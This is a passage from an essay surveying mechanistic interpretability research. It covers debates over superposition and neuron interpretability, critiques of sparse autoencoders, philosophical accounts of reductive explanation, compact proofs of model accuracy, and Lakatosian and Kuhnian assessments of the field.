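Much of the earliest work on circuits studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described how it detects cars by combining wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread into a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, in which the network, short of neurons, had stored the car feature among unrelated ones so that later neurons could recover it. The example helped persuade researchers that they would have to separate a network's overlapping features, for instance with sparse autoencoders, before they could explain it.

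In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the circuit's discoverers, withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI startup Goodfire. The essay argues that the car was never hidden. Hiding a feature among others is useful only if something later recovers it, and Cammarata reports that "nothing reads that combination" of neurons. The original paper showed one such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no others published since.

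According to 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has matching left and right sides. Both a dog's face and the front of a car fit that description, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for dogs and cars. Researchers had misread the neurons because they relied on artificial images, which a procedure adjusts step by step until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the procedure kept producing pictures of dogs.

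Cammarata also reinterprets a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, the field's most famous example of a neuron with apparently unrelated meanings. According to 高, the team kept the artificial images closer to the way real images activate the network, and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces and jets of flame excite it, and round things suppress it. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it also covers images that contain neither. A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raises the possibility that a model's concepts may be coherent without matching any that people already have.

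### Networks with less room

Reinterpreting two examples doesn't refute a general hypothesis, but Cammarata also has broader evidence from training new networks. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could interpret. In new networks of the same size, trained on the same data but with architectural changes that researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the confusion came from poor architecture and poor tools, not from a shortage of neurons.

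If a shortage of neurons made networks mix unrelated things in single neurons, smaller networks should do so more. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and reports that the smaller ones didn't. A large version might have separate neurons for several kinds of car, while a small one has a single neuron for cars. In the most extreme test described, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors that had each responded to curves at a particular angle.

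This is the most persuasive part of the case, since the two views predict different results and anyone can repeat the training. But the test with ten neurons may have been too easy to pass. Overlapping features cause little interference only if they are rarely active together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A network without room for all its curve detectors would benefit from merging them, whether or not it overlaps rarer features elsewhere.

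InceptionV1 itself also provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found curve detectors that weren't apparent in any single neuron and that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. Cammarata's essay, however, is mostly about the later layers, and 高 reports that the autoencoder features Cammarata examined responded to a wider range of things than the original neurons did. Both results could be right if the dictionaries or the layers differed enough, but a direct comparison on the same layer would be more convincing than either.

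### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Cammarata extends the argument to language models. A neuron in a modern model can have positive or negative activations, and the essay treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of success have all changed since then, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

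The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Such offshoots are central to Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and branches into neighbouring ones as it learns. One neuron first detected the sound "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the combination arbitrary.

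An inventive reader can connect almost any two concepts in three steps, so if every odd combination counts as a branch, no neuron could be evidence against the theory. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because the intermediate steps should appear in order, each closely related to something the neuron already detected. Cammarata did this with the least interpretable neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory". It would help to know how often judges find equally reasonable chains between randomly chosen concepts.

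A technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. They reported three main results:

- Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had one role, or one role that had far more effect than the others.
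- Short descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. When researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.

Telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is an easy test because even a vague description could pass it. The simulation result is more impressive because the description has to predict activations token by token, though the result covers only the strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare "tornado" role. The two words have the same ending and Colorado has tornadoes, so one judge could call this role a branch of the Colorado meaning and another an accident.

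Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire wrote the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The work by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic comes closer. They looked at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It raises the score of "John" in both cases, which explains a pairing that would otherwise look arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

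### What the critics dispute

Some of the first objections were to the size of the claim. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises three researchers' views from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

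Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles for which someone can name a main function. Naming each part's function doesn't explain how thousands of parts jointly produce an answer, much as listing every employee's job title doesn't explain why a company went bankrupt. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

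*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) later measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on a token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those were unexplained, which is the middle of Cammarata's range for a different model, every token would involve more than 8,000 neurons that nobody understands.

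inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. The original measurement left out one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% in the paper. A different way of choosing the neurons, which ranks them all together, brings the figure down to 12%. None of these numbers tests whether 90% of poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai says that a study of that claim is still to come. A model could need a very large number of neurons and every one of them could have a simple role.

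Another objection is that the results may depend on the text researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main reason for interpreting models is to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that has one job on ordinary documents may have another on unusual ones. The post calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

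This objection applies to most of the field, including the circuits in earlier sections. It is a particular problem for claims about a neuron's function, since a rare second function would be easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions do apply beyond the text they came from. But text written to fit a description won't reveal what the description left out.

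The car circuit no longer supports superposition, unless someone finds neurons that read the hidden car feature back out. The broader hypothesis has lost its best-known example but still has other support. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but that the same overlap in MLP neurons would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be largely correct about neurons, but researchers would still have to separate overlapping features elsewhere in the model.

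### Why some corrections took longer

Other researchers revised the explanations of modular addition, group multiplication and fact storage within a year of publication, but the explanation of the car circuit in InceptionV1 stood for six years. Part of the reason is probably that anyone can train a new modular addition network on an ordinary computer. But InceptionV1 is also small by current standards, and its weights were available the whole time.

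A bigger difference is how exact the claims were. Nanda and colleagues gave a formula for the network's scores, so Zhong and colleagues could write a second formula and look for inputs on which the two disagreed. Meng and colleagues named layers, so others could compare editing those layers with editing the rest. The claim that a car was hidden among dog neurons included no prediction about which later component would recover it. Someone could have looked for that missing component in 2020, but the paper stated no result to check, and the artificial pictures of dogs made the interpretation look obvious.

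## Whether a network must have an explanation people can follow

When researchers gave up the explanations in the previous section, they replaced them with other mechanistic explanations. No researcher concluded that a network had no mechanism people could understand, though this may be true of some networks. A network's weights determine everything it does, but people may still be unable to describe how it works in terms they understand.

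### Four strengths of the reductive thesis

The reductive thesis holds that a network's parts and their interactions explain its behaviour. It has four versions, which differ in strength and are easy to confuse.

| | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | The weights and the rules of arithmetic fix the output for each input | Nothing |
| Decomposition | The network divides into parts whose roles people can describe separately | Evidence that, however people divide it, what each part does depends too much on the others |
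| Brevity | The description of the parts is short enough for people to follow | Evidence that every sufficiently accurate description is too long |
| Coverage | The short description is right about every input | One input on which it is wrong |

Determination can't fail because it is part of what "neural network" means. If a computer's output differed from the result of the arithmetic, engineers would blame the hardware or some other software, such as the program that picks a token at random from the scores. Determination also holds for a network with random weights, so it is no reason to expect an understandable mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation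 but may still not know its algorithm. Philosophers call a property weakly emergent if lower-level facts determine it but nobody can easily derive it from them. A network can have many such properties without violating Determination.

It might be impossible to divide a network into parts that can be described separately, but one bad division doesn't prove that. Suppose two units have activations of 40 and −33 on one input and 12 and −5 on another, and later layers use only their sum, which is 7 both times. Nobody could describe the role of either unit separately, but they could describe the role of the sum.

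Something similar happens in real models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a story-writing model with 33 million parameters using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers at once. The researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. With a standard crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained to avoid interactions between features. The model was the same in both cases, so the first result was largely due to how the researchers had divided the model into features.

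Whether Brevity holds depends on how accurate the description has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that people can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. Brevity could also fail because the network has no small set of general principles to describe. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often spread their competence over many fragments, each reliable only in its own region of inputs. Each fragment might then have a short explanation, but the full list would be too long to follow. Freeborn's examples come from areas such as geometry, algebra and games, and he leaves language models for later work.

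Coverage is hard to combine with Brevity. The full set of weights gives the right output for every input but is long, and a short summary such as "it predicts likely next words" leaves out nearly everything. Most published explanations avoid the problem by being limited in scope. The IOI circuit, for example, is limited to 15 templates.

### Deriving laws and describing mechanisms

Some objections to reduction concern a more demanding idea than mechanistic explanation. In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel described reduction as the derivation of one theory from another. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the two conditions in the textbook version. First, for each concept *F* in the higher-level theory, there must be a concept *P* in the lower-level theory that applies to exactly the same things:

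∀*x* (*Fx* ⇔ *Px*).

Second, the laws of the higher-level theory must follow from those of the lower-level theory, given these links. The usual example is heat. If a gas has a certain temperature exactly when its molecules have a certain average kinetic energy, physicists can derive laws about temperature from laws about how molecules move.

To reduce "name mover" in this way, researchers would need to find a condition on weights that, in any model, all name movers and nothing else satisfy, and then derive general laws about name movers from the arithmetic. Nobody has done this, and it may be hopeless, since even training runs that differ only in random seed can produce different mechanisms for the same task.

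A mechanistic explanation requires much less. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* reports a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. An explanation of GPT-2 small therefore has to describe only that model's parts, and it can be true even if no other model works that way. In *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007), the philosopher William Bechtel calls such explanations reductionist because they appeal to component parts, but distinguishes them from the reduction of theories.

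They also involve more than the parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up": at the parts, at how they fit together, and at what the whole system does in its surroundings. For example, the negative name movers made little sense on IOI sentences alone, and the job of one became clear only when researchers looked at ordinary web text.

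Looking up need not imply that the whole network acts on its own parts, as Craver and Bechtel argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*. When a different prompt changes what a head does, the prompt changes some activations and these change others. All the causes operate between parts at the same level, and the head is one of the parts that make up the network.

A chatbot or agent combines a model with other software, and sometimes includes several models that exchange messages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining each model may not explain how such a system behaves, much as understanding individual birds may not explain how a flock moves.

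### What the approach has to assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi spell out two assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability. The first, the Explanatory View Hypothesis, is that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Their case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has regularities, so data about the world has them too.
2. A network that does well on new data must have learned some of these regularities.
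3. Learning them gives the network internal structure, in the form of representations and computations that use them.
4. An ideal description of this structure would explain the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation".

The argument gives researchers a good reason to look inside a network that generalises, but less reason to expect that they will understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file exploits regularities in data without making the data easier to understand. They also accept that networks memorise some answers and may use collections of unreliable rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation might be a long list.

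The second assumption fills this gap. A network may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort, but there might be others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, that can't be translated into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability may be fundamentally flawed. According to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, models don't rely heavily on them. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

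Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and they don't define the class of complexity. They do suggest an analogy with computers: any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other such mind. But simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. A person could work through GPT-2 small by hand, taking about 40 years for a single token at one multiplication every ten seconds, and might still know no more about the algorithm than before.

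The principle that a network must have an explanation people can follow is hard to refute, like other claims that something exists. It becomes testable if researchers set limits, for example by requiring an explanation of a given behaviour to fit on 20 pages and predict 95% of a model's answers on new prompts. Repeated failure to find such an explanation would then count against the principle at that length and accuracy.

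### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that advanced AI models have explanations of this kind. Their argument has six premises:

1. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and they have properties that a few of the same parts would lack.
2. Scientists study such systems through high-level patterns. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
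3. Today's AI models are complex systems, and complexity makes them more powerful.
4. A useful explanation must be short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte, whereas the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
5. If so short an account could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.
6. An account that captures only the main patterns leaves out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

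They conclude that mechanistic interpretability probably can't deliver explanations that are both short enough to use and complete enough for safety. They add that its record has been poor.

The comparison with meteorology supports only part of this. Weather models ignore individual molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This is still explanation by parts, though the parts are large. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism on similar grounds, because mechanisms exist at many levels and no level is more real than the others. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks mechanistic explanations must start with single neurons, but it doesn't show that a large model has intermediate parts that people can understand.

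Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers looking for circuits also often use such patterns, in the form of directions in activation space. Circuit research differs from representation engineering less in the size of the parts it studies than in trying to trace the steps between those parts.

High-level laws can be short. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say the main obstacle is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden. They expect a theory of averages and other summary statistics, such as the laws relating a model's performance to its size. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think each can help the other. A law about average performance won't explain why a model gave a particular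 answer, so researchers would still need mechanistic explanations even if they found such laws.

The one-paragraph limit is too strict. What biologists know about cells fills many books, and they look up the part they need rather than keeping it all in mind. This works only if readers can understand one part without rereading the others, so anyone who rejects the limit has to rely on Decomposition instead.

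The fifth premise is true of some networks. The formula for modular addition could replace the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and this makes their explanation more convincing. But much of a language model consists of stored information. A short account of how the model retrieves facts needn't include the facts, just as a paragraph can explain how a library arranges its books without containing the books.

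Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago. But people may be able to follow a rule they failed to invent, once a network has found it. The trigonometric method for modular addition surprised researchers, yet it takes only a page to explain. Whether pedestrian recognition has such rules is an open question.

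### Unusual cases

The premise about unusual cases is the hardest to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did less well when they changed the task's format slightly. A defender can reply that researchers should be honest about an explanation's limits, as they are when they include error nodes in attribution graphs. But people can stay within those limits only if they can recognise an unusual case when it comes up. The objection also applies to representation engineering, since a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers on average may fail on an unusual prompt.

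Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how well feature-based explanations survive small changes of wording. In their opening example, the main features for a sentence about growing a pathogen describe the biological sense of "culture", but after a slight rewording they describe workplace culture. Across five models, the researchers replaced single words with dictionary synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, compared with about 16 for its transcoders.

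Some of the new features may have accurately reflected a change in the model. A synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed maximum for the difference between an autoencoder's reconstruction and the real activations anywhere in a region that contains a sentence and its rewordings. They retrained one autoencoder for GPT-2 to lower this maximum, and it fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay the same. They think this is because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Their guarantees cover one layer at a time, because the method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

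### Systems with no shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that advanced AI systems acting in the world will plausibly be computationally irreducible. Some ecologists use this term for a system whose future state can't be predicted faster than by letting it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day, but an ecosystem may allow no such shortcut. If advanced AI systems are also irreducible, studying their internals in detail would be an inefficient way to predict what they will do.

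The essay supports this claim by analogy with biology and doesn't prove it for any network. Even if the claim is true, people could still explain a network's behaviour afterwards. The essay quotes ecologists who say that researchers can often analyse an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it.

A reader replied to the essay that understanding a network's internals can allow rough predictions even when detailed ones are impossible. Without running the chess program AlphaZero, nobody can list the moves it will make, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's author agreed that exact predictions are out of reach but remained fairly pessimistic about rough ones. An irreducible network could therefore still have an explanation, though irreducibility would rule out some uses of it.

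### A chip that engineers already understand

Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6507, the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely. It reads an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording ran a simulation of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

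They first disabled one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these helps with some basic operation, such as adding two digits, that a game may or may not need while starting up. A careless researcher could mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor", though none is specific to that game.

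Other methods also found patterns that said little about how the chip works:

- Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those shown had a direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some real connections and missed others.
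- A method for summarising all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

All the methods had perfect data, so more data wouldn't have helped. They still failed to find the chip's mechanism, which satisfies even Brevity and Coverage. The failure of sparse autoencoders, or of any other tool, therefore doesn't show that networks have no understandable mechanism.

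The study doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. A small team designed the chip as a set of modules that engineers could understand, whereas networks are not trained to have such modules. Jonas and Kording also studied the chip running only three games. They acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers can do something similar by writing thousands of sentences that differ only in which name occurs twice.

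### Explanations that shorten a proof

Researchers can test Brevity more directly by measuring how much computation an explanation saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model, but it takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly the same accuracy with a much shorter calculation.

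Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness is this number divided by the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. In the researchers' explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so inputs with close numbers are harder.

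There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The first way to check fewer of them relies on attention producing a weighted average. For example, if the model is right on every sequence that combines 50 and a final 30 with copies of either 10 or 20, it must also be right on 10, 50, 20, 30, which contains both. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

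Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, the head gives them so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The proof then assumes the worst-case values instead of checking each one, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
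| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guaranteed accuracy is 25 points lower. Since the models are almost always right, that drop comes entirely from what the third proof fails to capture.

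The trick in the last row shows how understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose a score is the sum of *f* and *g*, which both depend on a number *y*. When *y* is 1, *f* is 10 and *g* is 0. When *y* is 2, *f* is 0 and *g* is 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each separately can guarantee only 0. If researchers know that *g* depends mostly on *y*, they can add *g*'s average for each *y* to *f* before looking for the worst case, which raises the guarantee to 10.

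Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some of their proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, which is nearly but not exactly true. The closer a model came to this, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

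Later work extended the method to networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that an MLP in a modular addition network approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes roughly one thin strip of that area, so a single formula can describe them all. The aim is a proof whose length grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running the MLP on every input takes a number of steps proportional to their product.

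### Noise that no one can summarise

Compact proofs give weaker guarantees when many small errors combine. In the attention calculation above, the simplified version is very close to the real one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the calculation and assumed the worst case for every error, the possible total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

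If 100 unexplained parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total error is typically about 10, because most of the errors cancel. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. A tighter bound requires a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists.

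A weak guarantee alone doesn't show whether the explanation is false, leaves out something important, or describes everything of interest while the rest is noise that happens to be harmless. A short proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence that Brevity and a form of Coverage hold together, because the proof accounts for every input. The lack of such a proof is much weaker evidence that they don't.

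Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how researchers could in principle build a proof automatically from a crosscoder instead of writing it by hand. The largest possible error after layer *l* is

*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *t*ₗ,

where *K*ₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and *t*ₗ is the new error it introduces. If *K* were 3 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even with no new errors. The method gives useful guarantees for single MLP layers of the 33-million-parameter story model, but none for the model as a whole.

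Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could account for errors that usually cancel, but they would no longer guarantee the model's accuracy.

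## Judging the research programme as a whole

When an explanation or a tool fails, researchers can always look for a better one, so no single failure settles whether mechanistic interpretability is worth pursuing. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how it develops over time.

### Core and adjustable assumptions

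According to Lakatos, a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members keep even when a prediction fails, and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust instead. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws implied, they kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Astronomers later tried the same thing with Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

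Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. A degenerating programme only explains away its failures after the event. He set no time limit, since a young programme may need years to produce results. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a limit, no one ever has to abandon a programme under this standard. Lakatos replied that researchers may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its record, though journals and funders may reasonably decline to publish or fund their work.

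Mechanistic interpretability has no official core, but most work in the field relies on these assumptions:

- Features exist: networks represent properties of their inputs, and these representations affect the output.
- Circuits exist: components work together in steps that carry out particular behaviours.
- People can describe the parts separately and then combine the descriptions.

Researchers have adjusted a great deal around this core.

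| Problem | Adjustment | What the adjustment newly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Many neurons respond to unrelated things | Features are directions, not single neurons | Dictionaries should reveal features that no single neuron shows. They did find missing curve detectors in InceptionV1 |
| Ablating the name movers does little damage | Other heads make up for the loss | Removing both groups should do more damage than the separate removals add up to. It does |
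| Circuits change with the sentence template | Each circuit covers only its own template | Little, until someone can predict which templates share a circuit |

By Lakatos's standard, treating features as directions was a progressive step, even if the reason originally given for it was wrong. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons, but still wants researchers to study the network's neurons and circuits. This objection challenges the programme's protective belt but not its hard core.

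### Repairs to sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders includes a long chain of repairs. The standard training penalty makes them underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its true strength is *a*, training looks for the strength *z* that minimises

(*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*,

and the minimum is at *z* = *a* − λ/2. With *a* = 4 and λ = 1, the autoencoder reports 3.5. Researchers call this shrinkage.

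One way to avoid shrinkage is to penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders trained this way had some features that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and people often could not make sense of them. The penalty depends only on how often features are active on average, so it is the same for two features each active on 26% of tokens as for one active on 50% and another on 2%. The team therefore added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. The squares add up to 0.14 for the even pair and 0.25 for the uneven one, so the uneven pair is now penalised more. This change removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

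Each repair worked, but it fixed a side effect of the method and led to no new predictions about language models. Better autoencoders would count as progress in Lakatos's sense if they let researchers discover or do things they couldn't before.

### A paradigm in crisis

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) offers a different way to describe the field's situation. Kuhn thought that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers use it to solve puzzles. When too many puzzles remain unsolved, the science enters a crisis. Researchers start to question basic assumptions, and eventually most of them move to a new paradigm.

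People often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it hasn't yet reached the first of these stages. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field inherited a paradigm from neuroscience. It took from neuroscience the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, and ablation resembles experiments in which neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain. Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. Researchers in the first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied single neurons and struggled with those that had several meanings. The second began in 2022 with superposition and dictionaries of features, and by mid-2025 Sharkey thought it was in crisis too.

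One unsolved puzzle is how to define a feature satisfactorily. Small dictionaries miss features, while larger ones split a feature into several narrower ones. A general feature can also stay inactive on some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already covers that word. Researchers call this absorption, and it suggests that using as few features as possible is the wrong goal for a method meant to find a network's real parts.

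Sharkey tentatively proposes dividing up the weights instead of the activations. The components have to add up to the original weights, as (4, 0) and (1, 3) add up to (5, 3), so together they can't leave out any mechanism. Countless sets of components meet this requirement, so the method looks for simple components, only a few of which the network needs on any given input. It may still divide the weights badly. In 2025 these methods were not yet robust enough, or usable on large enough models, to show that they solved the puzzles in practice.

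A commenter replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument and found it read just as well. Sharkey replied that the method keeps most second-wave ideas because it is meant to fix that wave's problems. The method would still alter the core described above, since it treats mechanisms as basic and defines features as whatever properties of the input trigger those mechanisms.

Another commenter asked what to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the problems that matter. Sharkey had already written that researchers needn't be happy with the paradigm they have, and that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. So the two sides disagree more about the word than about the state of the field. Kuhn's framework also describes researchers' confidence, and Sharkey's evidence for a crisis is partly a sense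 of the field's mood, which can change for bad reasons. Lakatos's question of whether the adjustments lead to successful predictions is harder to answer but more informative about the approach.

### The test that sparse autoencoders lost

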